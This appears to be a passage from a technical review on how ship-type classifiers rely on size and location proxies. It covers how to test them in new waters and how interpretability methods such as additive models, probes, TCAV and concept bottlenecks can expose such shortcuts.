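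A simpler breakdown showed that length served as a proxy for ship type in satellite radar images. In *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness using Latent Space Representations*, Vinge, Belenguer-Plomer and colleagues (2026) used a large pretrained model to compress images of ships near U.S. ports. They then trained a random forest to sort them into cargo ships, tankers and vessels with ship-type codes in the thirties, such as fishing boats and towing vessels. The classifier was right 62% of the time, compared with 45% for always answering "cargo".

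When they looked separately at ships above and below 100 metres, they found that the forest was roughly dividing ships at that length. They say they cannot conclude that it identifies type any better than length alone would. Even the 62% may be too high for new ships, because they drew up to four overlapping images of each ship and do not mention keeping each ship's images in the same set.

### Location as a proxy

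Location is a strong clue to ship type, since fishing boats gather on fishing grounds and tankers at oil terminals. But it is hard to transfer to new waters, because a model that has learned the fishing grounds off Denmark has no information about those off Peru.

In *Architecture for Trajectory-Based Fishing Ship Classification with AIS Data*, Sánchez Pedroche, Amigo and colleagues (2020) left position out of a classifier that separates fishing vessels from other ships. A model that used local context would need rebuilding for every new area, and a crew could evade it by fishing illegally outside the grounds it had learned. They instead described each stretch of 50 AIS positions by its speed, changes of course, distance and timing.

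Their data covered three days in Danish waters, and they did not test the classifier anywhere else. They assumed that a ship behaves the same way in any waters, but local conditions, such as the marked traffic lane off Taiwan, also affect movement.

A version with only speed, change of course and total time did about as well as the full one. Every stretch has the same number of positions, and AIS sets transmit more often when a ship is fast or turning, so total time partly measures the transmission rate. This feature might work in any waters with AIS, but not with radar, which Sánchez Pedroche and colleagues also wanted the method to handle.

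Their Danish results may also depend on the same ships appearing in both the training and test sets. They split 118,283 stretches 70/30 between the two sets and describe no step to keep each ship in only one. One cargo ship supplied 18 tracks, each of which could yield several stretches.

Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, took the opposite approach and made location the main input. They wanted to map fishing worldwide, including by vessels that broadcast nothing, so they had to work from satellite radar. For each vessel, their neural network used a length estimated from the radar image and 11 maps of the surrounding 100 kilometres or so. The maps showed:

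- the density and average length of vessels in the area
- water depth and distance from port
- the presence of small and large non-fishing vessels, according to AIS
- water temperature, current speed and how much each varied
- chlorophyll, a sign of plankton

The network correctly classified 90.5% of test vessels as fishing or non-fishing. Paolo and colleagues divided the ocean into one-degree squares, took test and training vessels from different squares, and removed a half-degree strip around the test squares. This is much stricter than a random split. But the test squares were still scattered among the training squares, so the 90.5% applies to new parts of familiar seas rather than to an unfamiliar ocean.

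The test also left out untracked vessels, which are the ones of most interest, because its labels came from ships that broadcast AIS. Paolo and colleagues estimate that 72% to 76% of industrial fishing vessels are not publicly tracked. To use the network on untracked vessels, they had to assume how common fishing vessels were. When they assumed that two-thirds of vessels were fishing vessels, the network classified 77% of untracked vessels as fishing, and when they assumed one-third, it classified 63%. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but it was more than half under either assumption.

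They expect more errors where the local fleet is unusual. Near wealthy cities and in the fjords of Norway and Iceland, the network may misclassify pleasure boats as fishing vessels. In Southeast Asia, where few vessels broadcast, it may miss fishing vessels. These errors partly cancel out on a world map. An inspector deciding whether to board one boat would need evidence about that boat, because many innocent boats are also small and on fishing grounds. Global Fishing Watch's *An AI Breakthrough in Ocean Monitoring* describes a newer system that uses optical images and also estimates the speed of nearly every moving vessel, which could provide some of that evidence.

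A fall in performance in new waters is hard to interpret without a baseline. *EnvShip* (2026) compares programs that forecast where ships will go. When the researchers moved one neural network from Danish to U.S. data without retraining it, its average error rose from 87.0 to 101.5 metres. The error of dead reckoning, which extends a ship's current course and speed, rose by about as much, from 91.6 to 106.5 metres. Dead reckoning learns nothing from training data, so the U.S. tracks must have been harder to forecast, and the network's larger error does not show that it had learned habits peculiar to Danish traffic. Two other networks got worse by about 20 metres, of which perhaps 5 came from relying on Danish patterns.

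### Missing and wrong dimensions

A classifier that relies on dimensions can also fail because the dimensions are wrong. *Data Processing Framework for Ship Performance Analysis* (2022) reports that about 18% of ship dimensions in AIS are inaccurate. An error of one metre in length will rarely change a label, so the share of wrong predictions need not be 18%. But a length entered in feet instead of metres makes a ship seem more than three times as long as it is.

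Meyers, Yilmaz and Luther, in *Some Methods for Addressing Errors in Static AIS Data Records*, found several likely cases of this near Florida, among pleasure boats whose reported draughts were about three times too large. Missing values were more common. Among vessels over 30 metres long in 2019, about 7.5% reported no width and 21% no draught.

Recorded speeds can also be wrong. *Data integrity vs. inference accuracy in large AIS datasets* (2025) reports outliers and gaps in the speed data of tankers, which normally keep a fairly steady speed. A single faulty reading can set a trip's top speed, one of the main features in Nielsen's model, but it hardly affects the median.

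Dimensions can also help identify ships whose reported type is wrong. Meyers and colleagues fitted curves that predict a ship's width and draught from its length, with separate curves for each type. They used the differences between predicted and reported values to estimate whether a ship belonged to its reported type. A ship-tracking website gave a different type for 53 of the 487 ships with the lowest confidence, but for only 5 of the 210 with the highest.

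This method cannot catch a crew that has falsified the dimensions to match the type. Most of the low-confidence ships had the right type and an unusual draught, so a mismatch is a reason to check a ship rather than proof of a false type.

Radar images can be used to estimate a ship's length without relying on the dimensions its crew enters. Paolo and colleagues did this with a typical error of about 22 metres. That is accurate enough to catch a 200-metre tanker that reports the dimensions of a 40-metre trawler, but not a small exaggeration.

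### When a proxy is a fault

The best argument for relying on dimensions is that they follow from a ship's function, and a bulk carrier does much the same work in every ocean. Meyer and Kleynhans's dimensions-only model did well on new ships over a wide area. Their training ships came from the same waters, so the result is stronger evidence for using dimensions on new ships than for using them in new regions.

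Fishing fleets can differ greatly in vessel size. Near Florida, Meyers and colleagues had complete records for 36 fishing vessels, none longer than 40 metres. In Yan and colleagues' worldwide data, the average fishing vessel was 51 metres long. A model trained on the Florida fleet could learn that nothing over 40 metres is a fishing vessel, which would be accurate there but wrong for an average fishing vessel in the worldwide data.

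The relation between a ship's length and width also depends on things other than its function. For about a century, only ships up to 32.31 metres wide could pass through the Panama Canal, and Meyers and colleagues found many ships between 170 and 300 metres long with widths at or just below that limit. The limit rose to 51.25 metres in 2016, so a model trained on ships built for the old canal may misclassify newer ships with different proportions.

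Some ships have unusual dimensions for their type. Meyers and colleagues found 18 tugs with reported lengths over 150 metres, all of them pusher tugs or tugs joined to barges. They suggest that such vessels might belong with cargo ships or tankers, because their function and design differ so much from those of ordinary tugs. A classifier that labelled one a tanker would contradict its type code but might describe its function correctly.

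A converted ship's hull may not reflect its current use. The Maritime Executive's *conversions to livestock carriers accelerate as condition issues persist* reports that 134 of the world's 159 livestock carriers are older ships that owners converted to carry animals. Tierschutzbund Zürich (2026), a Swiss animal-welfare group that helped produce the count, says most of the fleet are decades-old former cargo ships. A model that only identifies cargo ships would still classify them correctly, but one that distinguishes between types of cargo ship, as Huang and colleagues' does, might classify a converted ship as its former type.

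These exceptions are probably a small share of world traffic, so dimensions are a good basis for classifying ships when compiling traffic statistics. But an inspector may be looking for these exceptions, and the same model could be wrong about every one of them. A proxy is a fault if it fails on the ships that matter to the user's decision, even if it works on nearly all the others.

### Average losses and group losses

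Recent tests on other kinds of tables also show that an average can hide this sort of failure. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine models pretrained on many other tables. The tasks included predicting who votes in the southern United States from data on other regions, and predicting high levels of lead in children's blood when household poverty differed from that in the training data. The AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060, and it fell least when the region changed.

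Those losses seem small, but they are averages over everyone in the test data. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) also gives accuracy for the worst-off group, using data from Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan:

| | Average accuracy | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, same state | 79.6% | 66.8% |
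| Standard model, different state | 78.2% | 64.2% |
| Best adapted model, different state | 79.2% | 76.9% |

The standard model's accuracy fell by only 1.5 points on average when it was moved to a different state. Even in the same state, its accuracy for the worst group was about 13 points below its average. The adapted model nearly closed that gap and slightly raised the average, so the worst group's low accuracy was not simply due to a lack of information in the data.

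The same arithmetic applies to ships. If q is the share of ships with misleading dimensions, then:

Overall accuracy = (1 − q) × accuracy on typical ships + q × accuracy on misleading ships

Suppose a model correctly classifies 96% of typical ships and 30% of misleading ones. Its overall accuracy is 93% where 5% of ships are misleading and 80% where 25% are, even though its accuracy within each group is unchanged. An analyst who knows the accuracy for each group can estimate the model's overall accuracy in a new region from a register of the local fleet, as long as the group accuracies stay the same there.

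### A test protocol

A practical test could change the conditions in three stages:

1. **New ships.** Put each ship in only one set, using its IMO number where it has one. Create any synthetic rows and fill any gaps after the split, using only the training ships. Run a random split as well, because a much higher score on it suggests that the model recognises individual ships.
2. **New regions.** Leave out a whole sea, and remove from the training data any ship that also appears there. Then train a second model on some of the ships in that sea and test both models on the rest. If the local model does no better, the waters are probably just harder. If it does much better, the original model's rule has not transferred well.
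3. **New fleets.** Leave out ships by flag, owner or age. Then test the model on ships with a missing or doubtful type, after looking up the true type in a register. For an inspector, this is the closest stage to real use.

At each stage, the analyst should report recall for each ship type, separately for ships of typical and misleading size. An unweighted average of these figures is also useful, because it does not change when one region has more tankers than another. If accuracy falls mainly because there are more ships of misleading size, the model is probably relying on size. If it falls equally for both groups, the cause is more likely poor data, harder waters or a different proxy.

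The report should also include the number of ships in each group, since many groups will be small. If a model correctly classifies 16 of 20 short tankers, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 58% to 92%. More trips by the same 20 tankers would do little to narrow this interval, so the analyst may need to collect data on more short tankers from several regions.

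## Readable models and concept probes

Trials in new waters can reveal that a classifier relies on size, but only after someone has collected data on ships that expose the problem. Inspecting the model might reveal it sooner. An analyst can train a model that is simple enough to read, using decision trees, or search a neural network's internal values for a concept such as "is trawling". Most concept methods do not work on random forests and boosted trees because these models have no internal layers to search.

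### One curve for each feature

A generalised additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

log odds of "tanker" = β₀ + f₁(length) + f₂(top speed) + f₃(width ÷ length) + …

The log odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability, so 0 means 50%. Each curve f can have any shape but depends on only one feature, so a single graph shows everything the model does with length. Some versions add a few terms for pairs of features, which a reader can view as heat maps.

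An explainable boosting machine is an additive model made of trees. As *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023) explains, the algorithm takes the columns in turn and fits a shallow tree to each one alone. All the trees for one column add up to a stepped curve. In ordinary gradient boosting, a tree can split on length and then on speed, so no single curve describes the effect of length on the prediction.

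Here is an invented example for a long, slow ore carrier, in waters where a quarter of the ships are tankers:

| Term | Log odds of "tanker" |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −1.1 |
| Length of 290 m | +1.2 |
| Top speed of 13 knots | +0.8 |
| Width ÷ length | −0.4 |
| Total | +0.5 |

A total of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 62%, so the model classifies the ship as a tanker. Without the length and speed terms, the total would be −1.5, a probability of 18%. Size and speed outweigh a hull shape that suggests it is not a tanker, and the analyst can see this before any such ship appears in the test data.

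### Asthma and pneumonia

A well-known argument for readable models comes from medicine. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of these models was a set of readable rules, including the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

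The pattern in the data was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A model that used this pattern to decide who could stay at home would have kept asthmatic patients from the care that was saving them. Although the neural networks were the most accurate models, the researchers chose logistic regression instead. They could have corrected the asthma problem, but they were more worried about similar patterns that they could not see.

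Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem and trained an additive model that included ten pairs of features on data from the same study. The data covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so in this case the readable model was no less accurate. It again gave asthma a negative score, which an expert could delete or redraw. It also gave negative scores to chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason, which nobody had noticed in the original study.

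An importance ranking might not have revealed the problem. A doctor would expect asthma, a lung disease, to matter in pneumonia, and a ranking does not show the direction of the effect.

### Reading a length or speed curve

Asthma stood out because doctors knew that it should raise the risk. A curve in which long ships are more likely to be tankers contradicts nothing that a shipping expert knows, so the expert has to look at the details. These are some that could matter:

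- **A sudden drop.** If the curve for "fishing" plunges at 40 metres, the training fleet probably had no larger fishing vessels, as in the records from Florida. An expert who knows of 50-metre trawlers would object, much as a doctor would to the asthma score.
- **A narrow spike.** A spike at one exact length suggests that the model has memorised a ferry that made many trips. In a speed curve for tugs, a spike at 9.02 knots would expose the averages that Yan and colleagues used to fill gaps.
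- **The value at zero.** Some datasets record a missing value as zero. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a heart rate of zero, which meant that it was normal or that nobody had measured it.
- **The ends.** Few ships are extremely long, so the curve there may rest on a handful of cases.

A jump in a curve can be real. For example, a width curve could have a real step near 32.3 metres, the old limit for the Panama Canal. Caruana and colleagues found small jumps in the risk of death at ages 67 and 86 and could not tell whether they were real. They suggest that the jump at 67 might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance.

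The curves describe the additive model, and an existing random forest may use the same columns differently. Training an additive model on the forest's data is a good way to find suspicious patterns that the forest could also have learned, but the analyst still has to test the forest for them.

### When the curves are not unique

Correlated features cause a more serious problem, because very different curves can give the same predictions. With hull measurements, the ambiguity can be exact. A ship's perimeter is 2 × length + 2 × width, so for any number k:

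k × perimeter − 2k × length − 2k × width = 0

Adding these three terms to the perimeter, length and width curves does not change the prediction for any real ship. But if the length curve originally rose by 0.01 per metre, choosing k = 0.01 makes it fall by 0.01 per metre. One analyst could then report that length counts towards "tanker" and another that it counts against it, even though their models make the same predictions.

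Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, show that approximate relations cause nearly the same problem. They generated data in which the outcome depended directly on three features. They trained one additive neural network on those features and another with one of the three replaced by a feature that had helped to generate it but did not directly affect the outcome. The error rose from 0.528 to 0.539, about as much as it varied between training runs. The two models were therefore almost equally accurate, although they used different sets of features to predict the outcome.

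Training methods can make the choice of curves more stable without making it correct. According to *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025), taking the columns in turn limits the effects of correlation. Another method is to penalise correlation between the curves' outputs, but Zhang and colleagues found that the curves could still depend on each other in ways that a correlation coefficient misses. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, derive uncertainty bands for the curves without the usual repeated retraining. These bands help readers judge whether a bump is noise, but the shape of a curve with a narrow band can still be due to the other columns in the table.

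For ships, the analyst should first remove calculated columns such as perimeter and area, then compare the length curve with and without the remaining hull columns. If the curve changes direction, its slope is not good evidence of the effect of length alone.

### Probing a neural network

No column in an AIS table records whether a boat is trawling, so an additive model can't have a curve for it. A neural network that reads the whole track might work it out. Such a network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe tests whether those numbers contain the concept:

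1. Collect tracks that people have labelled as trawling or not trawling.
2. Run each track through the trained network and record the activations, h, at one layer.
3. Fit a simple classifier, w·h + b, that predicts the label from the activations. The network itself doesn't change.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on ships that it was not trained on.

Trawlers move slowly while fishing, so if the other tracks all come from ships at full speed, the probe may detect slow movement instead of trawling. Those tracks should also include some from slow boats doing other work, such as the old trawler that guards a cable-laying site.

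The main objection to probes is that a network may contain information it doesn't use. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, make this point about their own probes: finding a concept in the activations does not show that it affects the prediction. A small example makes the difference clear. Suppose a layer has two activations, and the direction v = (0.6, 0.8) represents trawling. For one boat the activations are (2, 1), so the amount of "trawling" is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Removing it leaves the activations h − 2v = (0.8, −0.6). Two networks could share this layer but calculate the fishing score differently:

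| Fishing score | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Network A: 2h₁ − h₂ | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Network B: 0.8h₁ − 0.6h₂ | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A probe would be equally accurate on both networks, but only network A uses the concept. Researchers can therefore answer the objection by removing or altering the concept and checking whether the output changes.

Even this test has weaknesses. As with Adler and colleagues' method, removing the trawling direction may also remove information about size and speed, which are correlated with trawling. The network may also encode the concept in a second direction, in which case removing the first changes little.

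### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, measure a network's response to a concept without removing it. They train a linear classifier to separate the activations of concept examples from those of random examples. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction at right angles to the boundary between the two groups. For each case, they then calculate how the score for a category changes with a very small step in that direction:

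Sensitivity = (gradient of the category's score with respect to h) · v

This is 0.4 for network A and 0 for network B. The final result, the TCAV score, is the share of cases in a category with a positive sensitivity. If 180 of 200 fishing tracks have one, the score is 0.9. The score counts only the sign of each sensitivity, so a network that barely responds to trawling could score as high as one that depends on it.

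Any set of examples, even a meaningless one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random examples, and keep the concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. An analyst can also replace the random examples with a second concept. Here, comparing trawling with other kinds of slow movement would be a better test than comparing it with random tracks.

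The researchers tested TCAV on photographs with captions. They measured each network's accuracy on photographs without captions to find out whether it relied on the image or the caption. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. When 50 people looked at highlighted pixels instead, they identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time.

The user has to think of the concept first. The method also needs gradients, which a random forest lacks because its output changes in steps.

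### Varying how much a network knows about age

In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022), Brown, Tomasev and colleagues answer the objection to probes by training many networks that contain different amounts of the suspect information. The networks were trained to detect conditions such as effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays, and the suspected shortcut was the patient's age.

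A probe estimated age from the effusion network with an average error of 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 for always guessing the average age and 6.4 for a network trained to predict age. The effusion network therefore contained some information about age, although nobody had trained it to predict age.

They then gave the network a second output that predicted age. During training, they either rewarded or penalised the shared layers for helping this output, and they trained five networks at each of 25 strengths. For every network, they measured how well a probe could read age and how much the error rates differed between older and younger patients. If age is a shortcut, this difference should be larger in networks that encode age more strongly.

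| Training data | Correlation between the probe's error and unequal performance |
|---|---|
| Original | −0.22 |
| Biased, with an 11-year age gap between patients with and without effusion | −0.67 |
| Balanced by age | 0.12, not significant |

A negative correlation means that networks with more information about age performed more unequally, so the test found a strong shortcut where the researchers had created one. But the amount of age information in a network was, on its own, a poor guide to how unequally it performed. Among networks that let the probe predict age to within about nine years, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data and by 47% after training on biased data.

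In a skin-disease network, acne detection was also very unequal across ages, but the correlation with age encoding was −0.18 and not significant (p = 0.07). Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut does not appear to be the cause. But −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that counted as a shortcut in the X-rays, so a weak shortcut remains possible.

For a ship network, the second output could predict length, and the researcher would compare recall for long and short tankers. Brown and colleagues say that resampling or reweighting the training data could replace the second output. A random forest could also be trained this way, with more weight on short tankers and long cargo ships, but it has no layer in which to measure how much information about length it contains.

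### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model builds the intended concepts in from the start. Koh and colleagues divide the model into two stages. For ships, the first stage could use the track to estimate concepts such as "is trawling", "keeps a timetable" and "calls at oil terminals". The second stage would predict the ship's type from those estimates alone:

prediction = f(g(track))

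There are three ways to train it. The independent version trains g to predict the concepts and trains f on the true concept values. The sequential version trains g first, then trains f on g's estimates. The joint version trains both together, with a weight on concept accuracy. The independent and sequential versions could use a random forest for each stage, which makes this the concept method best suited to tree models. The joint version needs models that can be trained together, such as neural networks.

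An inspector can also correct a concept. If a photograph shows that a boat has no fishing gear, the inspector can set "is trawling" to zero, and the second stage calculates a new prediction. In a model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays, correcting two of ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3.

Bottlenecks can also weaken a shortcut. Koh and colleagues pasted images of birds from 200 species onto new backgrounds, and each species had one kind of background in training and a different kind in testing. A standard network misclassified 63% of the test images, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. Concepts such as wing colour occur in many species, so they had appeared against many backgrounds in training. By the same reasoning, "is trawling" would help most if the training data included trawlers of many sizes. If all the trawlers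 were short, the first stage could learn to recognise trawling by length.

The drawback is that someone has to label every training case with the concepts, and the navigational status that crews enter is too unreliable to use as the label for trawling.

A bottleneck can also leak extra information through its concept values. Suppose the first stage gives "is trawling" a value of 0.90 for short trawlers and 0.99 for long ones. Both values mean yes, but the second stage can use the difference to infer length. The model would appear to classify ships by behaviour while still using size. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) calls this a form of shortcut learning. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes leaked information about the final label from leaked information about other concepts, and reports that its leakage measures predict how well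 models respond to corrections.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a partial remedy, which is to round each concept to yes or no before the second stage. Values of 0.90 and 0.99 then both become 1, so the second stage can't use the difference between them to infer length. Rounding doesn't help if the first stage inferred the concept itself from length.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that leakage is not always a fault. When the list of concepts is incomplete, a model may need other information to be accurate, and a partial explanation is still useful. This is reasonable for a user who wants accurate predictions with some explanation, but less helpful for one who chose a bottleneck to keep length out of the decision. That user can check for leakage by testing whether predictions still vary with length among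 ships that have the same answers to the yes-or-no concepts.

### Tabular foundation models

Until recently, probes were of little use for tables because tree models, which have no layers to probe, dominated. That changed with TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables. It takes a labelled table and some new rows together and predicts the missing labels without further training. If it were used to classify ships, researchers could probe its layers.

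The first studies used made-up arithmetic. In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) gave TabPFN tables in which the target was a × b + c. A linear probe could read the product a × b from the middle layers, although no column contained it. Ship area is also a product, so TabPFN might reconstruct it from length and width. A probe trained across separate tables could not read the coefficients of simple equations, apparently because the network encoded them differently for each table. A trawling probe trained with a table of Danish data might therefore fail with a table from another sea.

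Single neurons are unlikely to stand for single concepts. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) looked for neurons in TabPFN that responded to particular diagnoses while the model made predictions about emergency patients. Most were not selective. On a selectivity scale where 1 means a neuron responds to only one concept, the highest value was 0.73, and the best match was statistically significant in two of four tasks. *XNNTab* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) describes a network for tables that splits its internal features into simpler ones and gives them readable names. A name can still mislead, since a feature called "tanker" might respond only to long ships.

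*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) bears on whether TabPFN uses the information it contains. The researchers switched off the model's attention heads, the parts that combine information from different columns. In the first layer, two heads concentrated equally strongly on a few columns, but only one clearly affected the output when removed. A head's concentration on a column is therefore not evidence that the model needs that column. The study used only two artificial datasets, and the layer where this head mattered most differed between them.

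A small effect from removing a part is also weak evidence that the part is unimportant. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) studied six of these models and found that their layers do overlapping work. A model that ran one layer repeatedly performed about as well as a six-layer model with five times as many parameters. If an analyst removes "trawling" from one layer, a later layer may be able to recompute it.

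Correlated columns remain a problem. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) gave TabPFN two informative columns and others calculated from them. Accuracy stayed high, but the network's attention moved partly to the added columns. With eight added columns, one of the two original columns was no longer in the top two by SHAP value.

TabPFN is also not immune to proxies. Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, added a column that averaged 1 for cases labelled 1 and 0 for the others. In the test data, they changed the 1 to −1. These are the accuracies after the change:

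| Dataset | TabPFN | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Bank customers | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Adult incomes | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Law students | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.19 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that TabPFN resists misleading correlations, but the law results contradict this, and the income results are weak evidence either way. In the income data, a model that relied entirely on the added column would label almost every test case 0 and still score about 0.75, because about three-quarters of the people have that label. The heart data are the best evidence for TabPFN, though they cover only 303 patients.

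TabPFN reduces the computation some older tests need. Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN*, point out that drop-and-refit importance needs no retraining, because the analyst can delete a column from the table and run the network again. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same ability to predict from any subset of columns. An analyst could delete all the hull columns together and see which tankers the network still classified correctly.
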